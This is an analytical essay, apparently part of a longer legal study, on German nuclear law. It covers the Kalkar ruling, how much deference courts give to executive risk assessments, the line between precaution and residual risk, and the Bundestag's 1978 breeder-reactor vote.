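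Two justices, Helmut Simon and Hermann Heußner, dissented. They agreed with the principle but gave procedure a larger role. They described the hearing as part of a "communication process" that could prevent a conflict between the rights of the two sides. They also thought that, if the procedure was strong enough, administrative judges could spend less effort on physics and more on how the officials had behaved, which judges are better prepared to assess. Benda, who had presided over the case and voted with the majority, thought some of the dissenters' phrases could be misunderstood. He agreed with Ossenbühl, whose opinion the Kalkar company had used, that neighbours take part to protect their rights and gain no share in governing by doing so.

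The dissenters were right about what judges do well, since a judge can tell whether officials displayed the correct plans much more reliably than whether a weld will crack. But an authority can follow every procedural rule and still license a dangerous plant, and a neighbour who wins on procedure gets a new hearing, which may end with approval of the same reactor.

In 1988, when the Mülheim-Kärlich plant had been in commercial operation for about a year, the Federal Administrative Court annulled its first permit because the authority had not properly assessed the plant as a whole after the plan changed. The authority issued a new permit, which failed in the same court in 1998 because officials had not investigated the earthquake risk thoroughly enough. The reactor never ran again. Neither judgment required the judges to say how much risk is acceptable.

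### Wyhl and the suspicion of danger

Around 1980, administrative courts disagreed about how closely to examine a safety assessment. In 1977 the court in Freiburg annulled the permit for a reactor at Wyhl because the plans included no concrete shield in case the pressure vessel burst. The court in Schleswig, dealing with the Brokdorf reactor, declined to review the executive's risk assessment at all. Benda described long trials in which experts contradicted each other and opponents of nuclear power pursued political aims. Some lawyers wanted special technology chambers with scientists on the bench. Benda considered this beside the point because judges could already call experts, and he thought the harder question was whether judges should make these decisions.

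The Federal Administrative Court addressed this in the Wyhl case on 19 December 1985 (BVerwGE 72, 300), beginning with a demanding view of precaution. An authority must consider even harm that scientists cannot rule out because present knowledge neither confirms nor refutes the causal link. German lawyers call this a suspicion of danger. The authority must also take theoretical considerations and calculations into account, not just engineers' experience so far, since a new kind of accident will not appear in the operating records.

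The court then made the executive responsible for investigating and evaluating these risks. Officials must consult scientists and consider every defensible view, not only the prevailing one. Once they have done so, an administrative court may not replace their judgement on a scientific dispute with its own.

Together, these two parts of the ruling let a neighbour insist that officials take a mere suspicion seriously, which matters a good deal with a new technology, but he can no longer try to persuade a judge that the suspicion is justified. The further the duty of precaution extends into uncertain science, the more the outcome depends on the authority's judgement, because a court has fewer facts to check it against.

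The Wyhl judges could build on the Kalkar ruling, in which the Constitutional Court had said in 1978 that the law leaves the executive to determine the kind and extent of acceptable risk. According to Benda, the Constitutional Court had also considered limiting courts to checking whether an official decision lies within the range of scientific opinion. The electricity company won the Wyhl case but never built the plant.

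### Airliners, dairy farmers and secret files

The most important later cases concerned waste. In 2003 the Federal Office for Radiation Protection licensed a store next to the Unterweser nuclear power station to hold up to 80 casks of spent fuel for forty years, behind concrete walls 1.2 metres thick. Two farmers who lived mainly from dairy cattle sued. One had pasture within 140 metres of the station's grounds. They feared that terrorists might fly an airliner into the building or fire armour-piercing weapons at the casks, and that dairies would refuse their milk after even a small radioactive release.

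By then the courts had turned the Wyhl rule into a standing formula, the executive's reserved function (*Funktionsvorbehalt*). The Federal Administrative Court's *Atomrechtliche Genehmigung; Aufbewahrung von Kernbrennstoffen aus dem Kernkraftwerk Unterweser im dazugehörigen Standortzwischenlager* (2012) sets it out in detail. The executive alone investigates and evaluates risks and decides which of them people must accept. Judges check whether the authority had enough data and respected the state of science and technology at the time. They then check whether it could regard its evaluation as sufficiently cautious, but on this point they intervene only if the evaluation was arbitrary. They need not call experts on every objection. They first discuss the objection with the parties, and they take evidence only if the authority's assumptions look refutable.

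The farmers still won their appeal. The authority had considered the crash of a fully fuelled Boeing 747 and concluded that radiation would stay below the evacuation threshold, but it had left out the larger Airbus A380, which was not yet in service. It argued that there would be few A380s, that their routes were unknown and that it lacked reliable design data. The lower court accepted this reasoning as not arbitrary, but the Federal Administrative Court rejected it. The court judged arbitrariness by the Act's purpose of protecting life and health, and required the authority to consider foreseeable developments if it had enough data for even a rough assessment.

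The Federal Administrative Court also objected to how the lower court had treated secret files. The authority had withheld or blacked out parts of its expert reports for security reasons. The lower court declared the missing passages irrelevant, so it did not have to use the separate procedure for deciding whether an authority may keep papers from a court. It had reduced its review to a plausibility check, yet expected the farmers to make precise objections to reports they could not read in full. The case went back for a new hearing. In 2013 the Higher Administrative Court in Schleswig annulled the licence for another store, at Brunsbüttel, as Dickel of the environmental group BUND recalled in a statement to the Bundestag.

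To strengthen the authorities' position, the Bundesumweltministerium's *Entwurf eines Siebzehnten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes* (2020) proposed putting the reserved function into an act of parliament for the first time. The lawyer Fouquet's *Gutachterliche Stellungnahme* for the Bundestag (2021) summarised the government's complaint that authorities had to prove a store could withstand an attack, but could not reveal their reasoning without helping attackers. In the government's view, judges with incomplete files tended to substitute their own technical assessments for the authorities', despite the reserved function.

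The Bundestag passed the *Siebzehntes Gesetz zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes* on 10 June 2021. The new section 44 is headed "Reserved function" but does not mention courts. Its first paragraph lets the authorities define which attacks an operator must be prepared for, and its second deals with guidelines on the necessary protection. Under the third, the protection is sufficient if it is secured "according to the assessment" of the licensing or supervisory authority. The Bundestag made one change to the draft of section 44, adding that authorities must also consider the hazard of the particular plant when they set requirements in a licence or a later order. The section covers only sabotage and other interference by third parties. For a burst vessel or an earthquake, the limits on court review still come from case law.

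The lawyer Wollenteit (2021), in *Stellungnahme von Rechtsanwalt Dr. Ulrich Wollenteit zum Gesetzentwurf der Bundesregierung*, opposed the bill before the Bundestag's environment committee. He regarded the reserved function as a "rule-of-law anomaly" and thought that writing it into the Act would shift power further towards the executive. Fouquet welcomed the section but conceded that it restricts access to justice. She wanted the judges to see the secret papers in a closed session of the main proceedings, as the Bundesrat, the chamber of the states, had proposed and the governing parties had promised in their coalition agreement. The government had constitutional doubts, because the plaintiff would then win or lose on evidence that only his opponent and the judges had seen. Fouquet's proposal was better, because a court that reads a secret report in full can at least discover that the authority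 overlooked an aircraft. The plaintiff will not see the report in either case, and gains nothing if the judges don't see it either.

### Value judgements and expert committees

A committee that decides how thick a wall must be also decides, in effect, how much danger the neighbours have to live with. Physicists can estimate how often a wall of a given thickness will fail, but they cannot determine by experiment whether that is rare enough. Critics of the open clause object that it leaves such value judgements to experts, who present them as science, and that the public never gets to vote on them.

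Benda granted most of this while he was still president of the court. He wrote that estimating the probability and extent of harm involves evaluation and cannot be settled by statistics alone. He also agreed with the law professor Papier that limits on air pollution are partly acts of political will. In practice, committees' rules largely determine what counts as the state of technology, and Benda added that they may even freeze it. This is a problem for the theory of dynamic protection, because if officials rely on a committee's standard and the committee rarely revises it, the standard may be as rigid as any statute, with less public debate behind it.

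He wanted the committees to have a balanced choice of experts, including those with minority views, rather than representatives of churches, unions and parties, who he thought would form a sort of rival parliament. He argued that if parliament could not write the safety rules itself, it should at least regulate who sits on these committees and how they work. Until it did so, courts should review the committees' guidelines in full. These measures would help against one-sided science but would do less about value judgments, because a balanced group of experts has no better claim than anyone else to decide how much risk a farmer should bear.

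The Kalkar judges instead replied that parliament had already made the main value judgement, since the Act requires the best possible protection and the probability of an accident must be lower the worse its consequences would be. The executive, headed by a minister, applies this judgement to a particular plant and has to answer for the result. The Federal Administrative Court has been more open about what remains to be decided. It holds that responsibility for the content of a risk assessment can ultimately only be political, and gives this as a reason for judges not to intervene. This argument is convincing where a minister really weighs the danger, but less so where the minister signs what a commission has recommended and the court then defers to the minister.

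Parliament is also better able to set technical limits than the argument from expertise suggests. Section 44, which was meant to strengthen the executive, contains a benchmark of 100 millisieverts for the radiation dose after an attack, and specifies that the calculation covers inhalation and seven days of external exposure.

The Federal Constitutional Court limited the idea of dynamic protection in its ruling on climate policy, the *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021). The Climate Change Act of 2019 set yearly limits on greenhouse gas emissions for different parts of the economy up to 2030. For later years, it required the government to set the limits by ordinance in 2025, with the Bundestag's approval. The court found this insufficient because parliament must set the size of the limits itself or give the government detailed criteria for them. It held that a vote to approve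 an ordinance is no substitute, because it lacks the special public function of the legislative process.

The judges cited Kalkar as the foundation of dynamic protection, but held that this idea was no objection to requiring a statute on emissions. They accepted that statutes can harm basic rights in fields where knowledge keeps changing. But the law on emissions had to set changes in motion rather than keep up with new knowledge, because people will develop and adopt alternatives in time only if they can see early on how much they will still be allowed to emit.

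The distinction makes sense for reactor vessels and carbon emissions. An official who examines a reactor vessel is pursuing a goal the Act already sets, and may need to change approach when new research appears. An emissions budget is a limited quantity that somebody has to divide between years and generations, and measurement can't determine how large each share should be. The acceptable level of nuclear risk lies somewhere in between. Scientists help to estimate the risk, but the decision to impose it on particular people looks more like dividing a budget than testing steel. The First Senate did not draw this conclusion, and the Kalkar judges had left the level of acceptable risk to the executive, so critics of the open clause can use the climate ruling's reasoning but can't cite it as precedent.

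The Bundestag complied in three months. In June 2021, two weeks after passing the section on the reserved function, it raised the reduction target for 2030 from 55 to 65 percent and put yearly reduction targets for 2031 to 2040 into the Climate Change Act itself.

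## Where precaution ends and residual risk begins

The Kalkar judges let officials decide how much risk the people near a reactor must accept. They first had to show that the constitution lets the state accept any risk at all on other people's behalf, because Article 2(2) of the Basic Law guarantees everyone the right to life and physical integrity, and a breeder reactor could conceivably kill thousands of people.

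### The duty to protect

Basic rights began as protection against the state. In a reactor accident, however, a company would do the harm and the state would only have issued the permit. The judges therefore relied on the duty to protect (*Schutzpflicht*), under which the state must also protect life and health from harm by others. The Constitutional Court had first derived this duty in 1975, when it struck down a law allowing abortion in the first twelve weeks of pregnancy. It applied the duty again in October 1977, after terrorists had kidnapped Hanns Martin Schleyer, the president of the employers' association. His family wanted the court to make the government exchange prisoners for him. The judges agreed that the state had to protect his life but let the government decide how, and the kidnappers later killed him.

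In the lectures by Benda and colleagues, Benda explained that the duty applies to dangerous technology even when harm is only remotely probable, and that the Kalkar judges deliberately left open where it stops. People can demand that the state keep the risk low, but Benda denied that they have a "basic right to a risk-free life". The duty covers more than deaths and injuries. In a 1981 case about aircraft noise at Düsseldorf, the court did not exclude psychological harm with physical effects, such as disturbed sleep, from the duty.

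### From certainty to practical reason

In Kalkar, the Federal Constitutional Court said that lawmakers can try to predict accidents from how often similar things have gone wrong before or, if they lack that experience, from simulations. Both methods give them only *Annäherungswissen*, approximate knowledge that any new experience may correct.

From this the judges concluded that parliament cannot owe anyone absolute safety. Demanding it would mean "die Grenzen menschlichen Erkenntnisvermögens verkennen" (misjudging the limits of human knowledge), and the state could then permit hardly any technology. Society has to make do with "Abschätzungen anhand praktischer Vernunft" (estimates based on practical reason). An authority may license a plant only if harm appears "praktisch ausgeschlossen" (practically excluded), judged by the state of science and technology. The judges called any uncertainty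 beyond this threshold "unentrinnbar" (inescapable), and all citizens must bear it as one of the "sozialadäquate Lasten" (socially adequate burdens) of living together.

The point about knowledge is hard to dispute, and so is the point about technology, since nobody can promise that a boiler will never explode or a train will never derail. But together they show only that the tolerable probability of an accident is greater than zero. They are as consistent with a limit of one in a hundred as with one in a billion, so the outcome depends entirely on what practical reason requires.

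The word "inescapable" is also doubtful. Although human knowledge will always have limits, a country can avoid the uncertainties of breeder reactors by not building any, and it can do so without giving up trains or boilers. The Trier law professor Marburger defended the ruling in *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem* but accepted that the law may reject a new technology that harms the common good. So the burden is inescapable for a farmer who lives next to a licensed reactor, but parliament can avoid or end it. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Urteil BVG zum Verfassungsbeschwerdeverfahren* (2016) largely upheld a statute that brought forward Germany's exit from nuclear power.

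The Kalkar judges also distinguished residual risk from residual damage (*Restschaden*). In Kommers's translation, the Act does not allow for residual damage from building or operating a plant, but it permits a licence even if nobody can rule out future damage with absolute certainty. If engineers know that a plant's normal emissions will make even a few neighbours ill, the authority must refuse the licence. It may grant the licence if they think that a vessel might burst once in a million years.

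This distinction is clear for a single plant but less so for a whole industry. Marburger pointed out that any safety standard short of perfection accepts the statistically certain deaths of many people. He thought lawyers should admit this openly, even if it shocks people at first. With enough plants and years, small probabilities add up to an almost certain death, though nobody knows whose. The ban on residual damage protects people from harm that somebody can foresee at a particular plant, but not from harm that is foreseeable only across many plants and years.

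### Danger, precaution and residual risk

German nuclear lawyers divide hazards into danger, precaution and residual risk, according to what the state must do about them. A danger (*Gefahr*) is a situation that will probably lead to harm if nobody intervenes, such as a growing crack in a coolant pipe, and the authorities must avert it. The term comes from police law, where officials judge the probability by ordinary experience.

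Precaution (*Risikovorsorge*) deals with harm that is uncertain but that nobody can rule out. Experts have little ordinary experience of such harm, so they have to extrapolate. Designers of water-cooled reactors, for example, assume that the largest coolant pipe might suddenly break in two, and they install emergency cooling in case it does. Residual risk (*Restrisiko*) is the risk that remains after these precautions, which people have to accept without further measures.

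Engineers had drawn a similar line before the lawyers did. In his lecture in the same series, the reactor engineer Dieter Smidt described how designers chose a "maximum credible accident" and built the plant to withstand it. Germans translated the term as *größter anzunehmender Unfall*, or GAU, and many took this to mean the worst accident that could possibly happen. Smidt stressed that it was only a design limit, which engineers had set conscientiously but in the end arbitrarily. They considered anything worse incredible, though not impossible. He added that parliament had not examined this approach closely and had apparently tolerated it.

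The three classes are harder to separate than they look. Section 7 of the Act mentions only precaution against damage, not risk. The Kalkar judges used all three ideas without defining them, and Benda remarked that their ruling did little to clarify the terminology and was probably not meant to. Ossenbühl wanted to keep the single concept of danger, because he thought nobody could say where danger ended and risk began. Police law already applied the word "danger" to anonymous bomb threats and vague suspicions of an epidemic, although the harm may be very unlikely in both cases. Marburger proposed to call a hazard a danger when it is excessive and so unlawful, and a risk when it is tolerable and so allowed. This distinction is easy to remember but useless for deciding a case, because an official has to know whether the hazard is excessive before he can choose the word.

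### Breuer's phrase

The classes matter mainly because they determine whether cost can limit a company's duty to protect people. The jurist Rüdiger Breuer worked them out for nuclear law in a 1978 article, and the Kalkar judges took the phrase "practical reason" from it. According to Benda, Breuer thought a company must avert dangers whatever the cost. It must also take precautions below the threshold of danger, but only if these are technically feasible and economically reasonable. People have to accept the risk that remains.

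Breuer and the court applied the phrase "practical reason" differently. *Grundrechtsschutz, technischer Wandel und Generationenverantwortung* (Lawrence 1989), a doctoral thesis on residual risk, gives this difference a separate section. Breuer seems to have used practical reason to mark the point where danger ends, with affordable precautions still due below it. The judges used it to mark the point where precaution ends too. If so, the two uses can lead to different results when an accident is so unlikely that a sensible person would disregard it, but a cheap valve would make it even less likely. The authority could still require the valve under Breuer's scheme, whereas under the court's formula the accident already belongs to the residual risk.

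The judges also left out Breuer's test of economic reasonableness. Benda found no direct statement in the Kalkar or Mülheim-Kärlich rulings on whether cost may count. He thought it constitutionally defensible to consider cost when setting the limit of residual risk, but not when deciding whether science requires a precaution and whether engineers can build it. It is hard to see how an authority could keep the two decisions separate.

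Marburger was more direct, calling it dishonest to conceal that safety efforts stop where going further would be economically unreasonable. A country has limited money, and safety requirements that shut down its power supply could endanger the same lives they are meant to protect. He agreed that cost must not count where there is clearly a danger, but people argue about the less clear cases. Marburger is right that cost will influence the decision anyway. If the authority considers cost openly, a neighbour can at least check whether the company exaggerated it.

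### The sliding scale

The judges' one firm instruction about the limit was that the probability of an accident must be lower "as the type and consequences of harm become more serious", in Kommers's translation. German lawyers call this the *je-desto* formula (the more, the less), and it too comes from police law.

Engineers define risk as the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose that an authority will tolerate the same average damage per year, *k*, from every kind of accident. Then the highest tolerable probability for an accident with damage *D* is

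*p*(max) = *k* / *D*

If the damage is a thousand times greater, the tolerable probability is a thousand times smaller. The court did not adopt this equation or set a value for *k*. It required only that the probability fall as the damage rises, so an authority could also lower it more than proportionally. This would make sense because a country can recover more easily from a hundred small accidents, one after another, than from a single disaster that kills as many people and empties a region.

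A burst reactor vessel shows how the scale works. Ossenbühl, using the German Risk Study of 1979, wrote that experts put the probability of a burst between one in a million and one in ten million per year of operation. An authority might tolerate an accident that kills 10 people if it happens no more than once in 10,000 years, which is an average of 0.001 deaths per year. If a burst vessel would kill 10,000 people, the same average allows a probability of 0.001 divided by 10,000, or one in ten million per year. The lower estimate just meets this limit and the higher one exceeds it tenfold, so even an authority with an exact limit would have to decide which expert to believe.

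The German Risk Study, which the research ministry published, estimated the risk of accidents at a large water-cooled reactor. Too few core melts had happened to estimate their frequency directly, so the engineers started from roughly how often valves, pumps and pipes fail and calculated how likely several were to fail together and melt the core. They then estimated the consequences, which depend partly on the weather and the time of day. Smidt thought the method was most useful for finding weak points. He said it had revealed that a relief valve might stick open before such a valve set off the accident at Three Mile Island near Harrisburg in 1979, and that German engineers had already called for an extra automatic valve.

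The figure usually cited from the 1979 study is about one core melt in 10,000 years of operation. The figures usually cited from its 1989 successor are about three accidents in 100,000 years that the safety systems cannot control, and about four core melts in a million years if the staff's emergency measures are counted. These figures are not directly comparable with the estimate for a burst vessel, because a core melt does little harm outside the plant as long as the containment holds. They also don't apply to Kalkar, because both studies dealt with water-cooled reactors.

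Lawrence counted 19 German nuclear power plants at the end of 1985. If each ran for thirty years, they would operate for 570 years in total. The chance of at least one core melt in that time is about 5.5 percent at the 1979 rate and about 0.2 percent at the lowest 1989 rate. These figures rest on the simplifying assumption that the plants are equally safe and fail independently of each other. Few people would describe an event with a one-in-eighteen chance as practically excluded, even though the annual chance for each plant looks tiny.

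Parliament could have ended the uncertainty about the limit by setting a number. Smidt reported an old Bavarian lawyer's objection that the legislature would then have to sentence so many people to death with a probability of one in 100,000. As an engineer, Smidt found it ostrich-like to avoid the question. Ossenbühl thought ministers could in principle set limits by ordinance for common types of hazard, but that the technology was still developing too fast. His concern is valid for design details, but a limit on total risk would not go out of date in the same way, because it would not specify how engineers have to meet it.

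### Absolute safety at Wyhl

The Freiburg judges who annulled the Wyhl permit in 1977 came close to demanding zero risk when they required a protective casing for the pressure vessel in case it burst. Ossenbühl explained that judges worried about this accident more than others because a core melt takes time, which may allow people to respond, while a burst vessel releases its contents at once and could cause a "catastrophe of national proportions". The Freiburg judges reasoned that risk depends on the damage as well as the probability, so the company had to exclude an accident on this scale "absolutely". In the formula, they set the tolerable probability at zero once the damage was great enough.

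The administrative court in Würzburg decided the opposite about a reactor at Grafenrheinfeld. It admitted that nobody could rule out a catastrophic failure of the vessel, but considered one "unlikely by human judgement". The court found better steel, tighter quality control and repeated inspections sufficient.

Ossenbühl thought that the two courts differed less in principle than it seemed, because even "absolute" exclusion rests on human judgement, and a casing can fail too. He also noted that the Reactor Safety Commission had originally wanted a casing for one particular plant, but later decided that better manufacture and inspection made it unnecessary. He suspected that the Freiburg judges would have ruled differently if they had known the commission's later view, which would mean that their demand for absolute safety depended on the commission's current opinion.

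The casing might even have made an accident more likely. Critics said it would prevent inspectors from examining the vessel from outside, so they might miss a crack. Smidt added that nobody had ever built such a casing and described similar mistakes elsewhere. Because designers had to assume that pipes would snap, they fitted heavy supports to stop the broken ends from whipping about. These supports could get in the way of inspections and expose workers to more radiation. Strict 1974 containment rules led manufacturers to use high-strength steels that were less tough and prone to welding faults. The industry later stopped using these steels. These examples show that the Freiburg judges could not be sure an added precaution would increase safety. They do not show that the judges asked for too much safety.

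The Kalkar ruling made the Freiburg standard constitutionally untenable, and the Federal Administrative Court ended the Wyhl case in the company's favour in 1985. But Ossenbühl insisted that the Act required precautions against a burst vessel, and the courts disagreed only about which precautions were enough, so a burst vessel did not simply become a residual risk.

### What "practically excluded" conceals

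The lawyer Bernd Bender called "practical reason" a *Leerformel*, an empty formula. Ossenbühl did not really disagree. He reviewed the tests that judges and scholars had proposed for residual risk, such as the best possible protection, a comparison with other risks, the balance of competing rights and the ratio of effort to benefit. None was sufficient alone. He wrote that all the legitimate tests would fit into the concept of practical reason, and added drily that they would fit even better if the concept was empty.

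"Practically excluded" expresses a value judgement, just as a committee's choice of wall thickness does, although it sounds like a finding of fact. Ossenbühl asked what criterion exempts a probability of one in ten million from precaution but not a slightly higher one, and found no answer in the law. Parliament and the executive may properly make such a choice, but they are less likely to have to defend it if everyone describes it as a fact about the reactor.

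The phrase "socially adequate" raises the same problem. In criminal law, it covers conduct, such as careful driving, that is so normal in a society that nobody treats it as wrong even if it might hurt someone. A breeder reactor was hardly a normal part of German life in 1978. Lawrence objected that the label assumes the judgement it is supposed to justify. It also doesn't explain how residual risk fits into the system of basic rights, which normally requires the state to name its legal ground for restricting a right.

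Courts tried to make the idea more concrete by comparing risks. In December 1980, in a case about the Stade nuclear power station, the Federal Administrative Court had to decide whether the legal limits on radiation from a plant in normal operation were strict enough. According to Ossenbühl, the judges found that the remaining risk was smaller than that of natural radiation, which is unavoidable from birth, and far smaller than other risks of life. They held that, by the standard of practical reason, nobody needed to take it into account. Ossenbühl accepted natural radiation as a substitute for experience, but rejected the popular comparison with traffic, which then killed about 15,000 people a year in West Germany. He argued that those deaths show how much risk the country already accepts and cannot justify adding more.

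He was right about traffic, and even the comparison with natural radiation works better for small, steady doses than for a rare catastrophe, because doses can be compared with each other. There is no similar natural benchmark for an accident that might make a district uninhabitable.

The court's reasoning also covers two kinds of uncertainty that deserve different treatment. The court traced the residual risk to the limits of human knowledge. This fits an accident that nobody has thought of, such as an unknown chemical reaction between a coolant and a new alloy. A company can't guard against it specifically, and an official can't be blamed for not requiring specific protection. But engineers knew that a vessel could burst, could describe the course of such an accident and had estimated its probability. If an authority does less than it could to prevent one, it's because somebody has decided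 the extra protection isn't worth having.

Bender therefore distinguished recognised dangers from unrecognised ones. He thought that people should in principle not have to accept any residual risk from recognised dangers. Ossenbühl considered this untenable and pointed out that Bender himself had allowed exceptions and a balancing of safety against effort. Bender's distinction is too strict as a rule for granting licences, since it would lead to the same result as the Freiburg ruling. It is more useful as a rule about what an authority must justify. An authority can plead ignorance of an unrecognised danger, but it has to justify accepting a recognised one by showing how unlikely an accident is and what further protection would cost.

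### Who bears the burden

According to the court, all citizens must bear the residual risk, but they do not bear it equally. Someone in Munich benefited about as much from the national electricity supply as Maas did, at a much lower risk. Marburger observed that each person's total technical risk depends on occupation, home and habits, and that the separate risks add up. A chemical plant worker who lives beside a motorway and near a reactor bears all three risks. People across the Dutch border also bore the reactor's risk, although they were not citizens of the state that had decided to accept it for them.

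The authorities do not consider this total when they license a plant. Lawrence complained that officials and judges examine each nuclear power station separately while the industry grows. Nuclear power supplied about 9 percent of West Germany's public electricity in 1975 and 36 percent ten years later. Each new licence could be lawful by itself even though nobody had ever asked whether the total risk was still socially adequate. Changing course also becomes harder as a country invests more. The industry's growth weakens the idea that people accept the burden through parliament, because the Bundestag's 1959 decision could not have been about a risk of that size.

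Future generations have the weakest position, since they cannot vote for the parliament that decides. Benda thought radioactive waste might be what really distinguishes nuclear power from conventional technology. He cited the legal scholar Hasso Hofmann, who argued that the state must not expose later generations to greater dangers than it could lawfully impose on people alive now. Benda agreed at least that an assessment of residual risk could not entirely ignore later generations. Hofmann's rule is attractive because it gives no special weight to either present or future people, but it is difficult to apply. Nobody can say what the state of science and technology will be in ten thousand years, or whether anyone will still know where the waste is.

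The sociologist Ulrich Beck made a different objection in *Risikogesellschaft* (1986) and *Gegengifte* (1988). He argued that industrial societies had learned to live with accidents by calculating them and insuring against them. Factory owners paid premiums, and the injured received compensation. This arrangement fails for the greatest hazards, such as nuclear and large chemical accidents, because no private insurer will cover the whole loss, which leaves people least protected against the largest losses. Beck thought it significant that engineers called the plants safe while insurers, who would have had to pay if the engineers were wrong, declined to insure them.

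Beck overstated this a little. Operators need cover for liability claims, and since 2002 they have had to provide for up to 2.5 billion euros. But a severe accident could cost many times that amount, and ordinary household policies exclude nuclear damage. The insurers' refusal is also poor evidence that an accident is likely. Insurers need many similar cases and losses that do not all occur at once, and a reactor disaster meets neither condition, however rare it is. Beck's point about compensation is much stronger. The court spoke of a burden that everyone shares, but after an accident the people nearby would suffer most of the loss, and the ruling does not oblige everyone else to compensate them.

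### No right to zero risk

Defenders of the ruling reply that a free state cannot owe anyone a life without risk. If people had such a right, anyone could stop a neighbour from driving a car or heating with gas, because neither is perfectly safe. To enforce it, the state would have to supervise almost everything people do. Protecting one person's life always restricts someone else's freedom, so the duty to protect must have a limit. They think "practical reason" describes that limit as well as the law can.

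Marburger also argued that because the Basic Law lists railways, air traffic and nuclear energy among the subjects on which the federation may legislate, its drafters must have accepted the unavoidable risks of these technologies. A list of legislative powers is a weak basis for this conclusion, because it determines which parliament may pass a law on reactors, including a law that bans them.

His practical argument is better. An industrial society depends on technology for its food, heat and medicine, and he thought that a return to pre-industrial production would cause unimaginable catastrophes. Assessing the risk of a technology therefore also means considering the risk of doing without it. This is plainly true of electricity as a whole, but it was much less clear for the breeder, because Germany had other ways of making electricity and the purpose of the Kalkar plant was to find out whether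 breeders were worth having.

Some defenders describe the matter as a conflict of basic rights, with the neighbours' right to life on one side and the company's freedom to do business on the other. Ossenbühl, who did not oppose nuclear power, doubted that publicly owned electricity companies could claim basic rights at all, and thought that if they could, the right to life would clearly outweigh the freedom to do business. In its 2016 phase-out ruling, the Federal Constitutional Court let a company wholly owned by another EU state rely on the right to property, but only as an exception. The case against requiring zero risk is stronger when it rests on everyone's freedom to use imperfect machines than when it rests on an operator's freedom to run one particular plant.

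The defenders also accept that some technologies are too dangerous to permit. They think everybody has a right to a state that tries to control the risks it allows, though not a right to zero risk. Marburger argued that, because the state has a duty to protect, it may not permit a new technology until people can adequately control its risks.

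## Parliament's duty to look again, and what the Bundestag did

By 1978, nobody in Germany had run a breeder reactor as large as the one at Kalkar, so it was uncertain whether its risks could be controlled. The judges still let parliament's 1959 decision stand, but they did not treat it as final.

### When the duty arises

If developments that parliament could not foresee when it passed a law decisively call the basis of its decision into question, the constitution may oblige it to examine whether the decision still holds. Parliament may then confirm the decision. The judges added that parliament would have to act again if there were signs that breeders were likely to prove dangerous.

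This is a demanding test. An accident that experts had considered practically excluded would probably meet it. A large fall in uranium prices might too, because the case for breeders depended on uranium becoming scarce. A change in public opinion would probably not be enough, since parliament's factual assumptions could still be correct.

Parliament judges first whether developments have gone that far. The Constitutional Court can review parliament's judgment but rarely overrules it. In the 1981 case about aircraft noise at Düsseldorf, the judges said they would find a breach only if a law had obviously become untenable and parliament had still done nothing, or had plainly made the wrong correction. They also allowed parliament time to gather experience with complicated subjects. This makes the duty hard to enforce, because a majority that supports a technology is unlikely to notice that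 its assumptions have failed, and the court will step in only once the failure is obvious.

In 1978 the judges accepted that parliament had not yet examined breeders in depth. Kalkar was a prototype, and the government and the Bundestag did not intend to decide on large-scale use before the 1990s, when they would know more, partly from running the prototype. The judges therefore did not require parliament to predict the effects of a plutonium economy before it had to decide whether to have one.

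The judges also refused to make the prediction themselves. They thought nobody could yet know whether breeder technology would do more good or harm. In such uncertainty, the legislature and the government bear the political responsibility, and courts should not substitute their own forecast, because the law offers no standard for choosing between forecasts. Legal training helps a judge decide whether a statute covers breeders, but it does not help him estimate how much electricity the country will need in forty years. Unlike judges, governments also answer to voters, who can remove them for guessing wrong.

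This argument is weaker where a wrong forecast could kill people. In March 1979, in a case about workers' seats on company boards, the court said that how closely it reviews a forecast depends on the subject, how reliably anyone can judge it and how important the affected rights are. These factors conflict for a breeder reactor, because the right to life is a reason for close review while the uncertainty is a reason for restraint. The Kalkar judges gave more weight to the uncertainty, so parliament has the most freedom where nobody knows how dangerous a technology is.

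### The vote of December 1978

The Bundestag's debate on the breeder on 14 December 1978 arose from a dispute about the reactor within the governing coalition of Social Democrats (SPD) and Free Democrats (FDP). It was not a response to the ruling. The dispute was older, and the recommendation on which the Bundestag voted, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Erste Beschlußempfehlung und Erster Bericht des Ausschusses für Wirtschaft* (1978), bears the same date as the ruling's headnotes. At a party conference in Mainz, the FDP had called for a commission of inquiry and wanted the reactor's third partial permit to depend on its findings.

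The coalition's resolution let construction and research continue so that parliament could eventually decide for or against this type of reactor with better knowledge and precise criteria. Because doubts remained, the Bundestag "expected" to hold a fundamental political debate and then vote again before the reactor started up. The same applied if the prototype was to breed more fuel than it used. A decision on a larger successor would have to wait until operators had enough experience with Kalkar. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Bericht der Enquete-Kommission „Zukünftige Kernenergie-Politik“* (1980) reproduces the wording.

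The resolution passed by 230 votes to 225, with six abstentions. All but one of the 225 belonged to the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU), according to the list of names in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 8/125* (1978). Most of the 225 did not oppose the breeder. The CDU/CSU's own motion on Kalkar, which the FDP speaker Wolfgramm had described as unconditional acceptance of the technology, had just failed by 225 votes to 237. The one opponent from outside the CDU/CSU was Herbert Gruhl, an environmentalist who had left the CDU that year and voted against both the motion and the resolution.

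All six abstainers belonged to the FDP. According to Marth, they had meant to vote against continuing construction, until three FDP ministers threatened to resign. Their votes would have defeated the resolution by 231 to 230. A defeat would have damaged the government but hardly affected the reactor project, since most members on both sides wanted construction to continue.

The CDU speaker Laufs said, in terms close to the court's test, that his party knew of no new findings that required parliament to revise its basic decision in favour of nuclear energy, including advanced reactors. Wolfgramm answered that the political responsibility stayed with parliament, whatever the judges had said about the executive's powers. So many members were chatting during his speech that a colleague interrupted to tell him nobody could understand him.

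Still, this was a more serious decision than the unanimous vote of 1959, because members had to choose between rival texts and record their votes by name. The condition was a resolution, not a statute, so it did not bind the licensing authority, and a later majority could remove it by another simple vote.

### The commission of inquiry

On 29 March 1979, a day after the accident at Three Mile Island began, the Bundestag unanimously set up the commission. It had seven members of parliament and eight outside experts, including Wolf Häfele, the first head of the Karlsruhe breeder project, and Günter Altner, from an institute for applied ecology in Freiburg. Parliament asked the commission, among other things, to work out criteria for accepting nuclear power, assess what would happen if the country gave it up, and advise on starting the Kalkar reactor.

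The chairman, Reinhard Ueberhorst of the SPD, opened the first meeting on 9 May 1979 by asking supporters of nuclear power to help design an energy supply that could manage without it, and opponents to name technical conditions under which they would accept it. The commission then took up a question that parliament had passed over in 1959, whether the country needed nuclear power at all.

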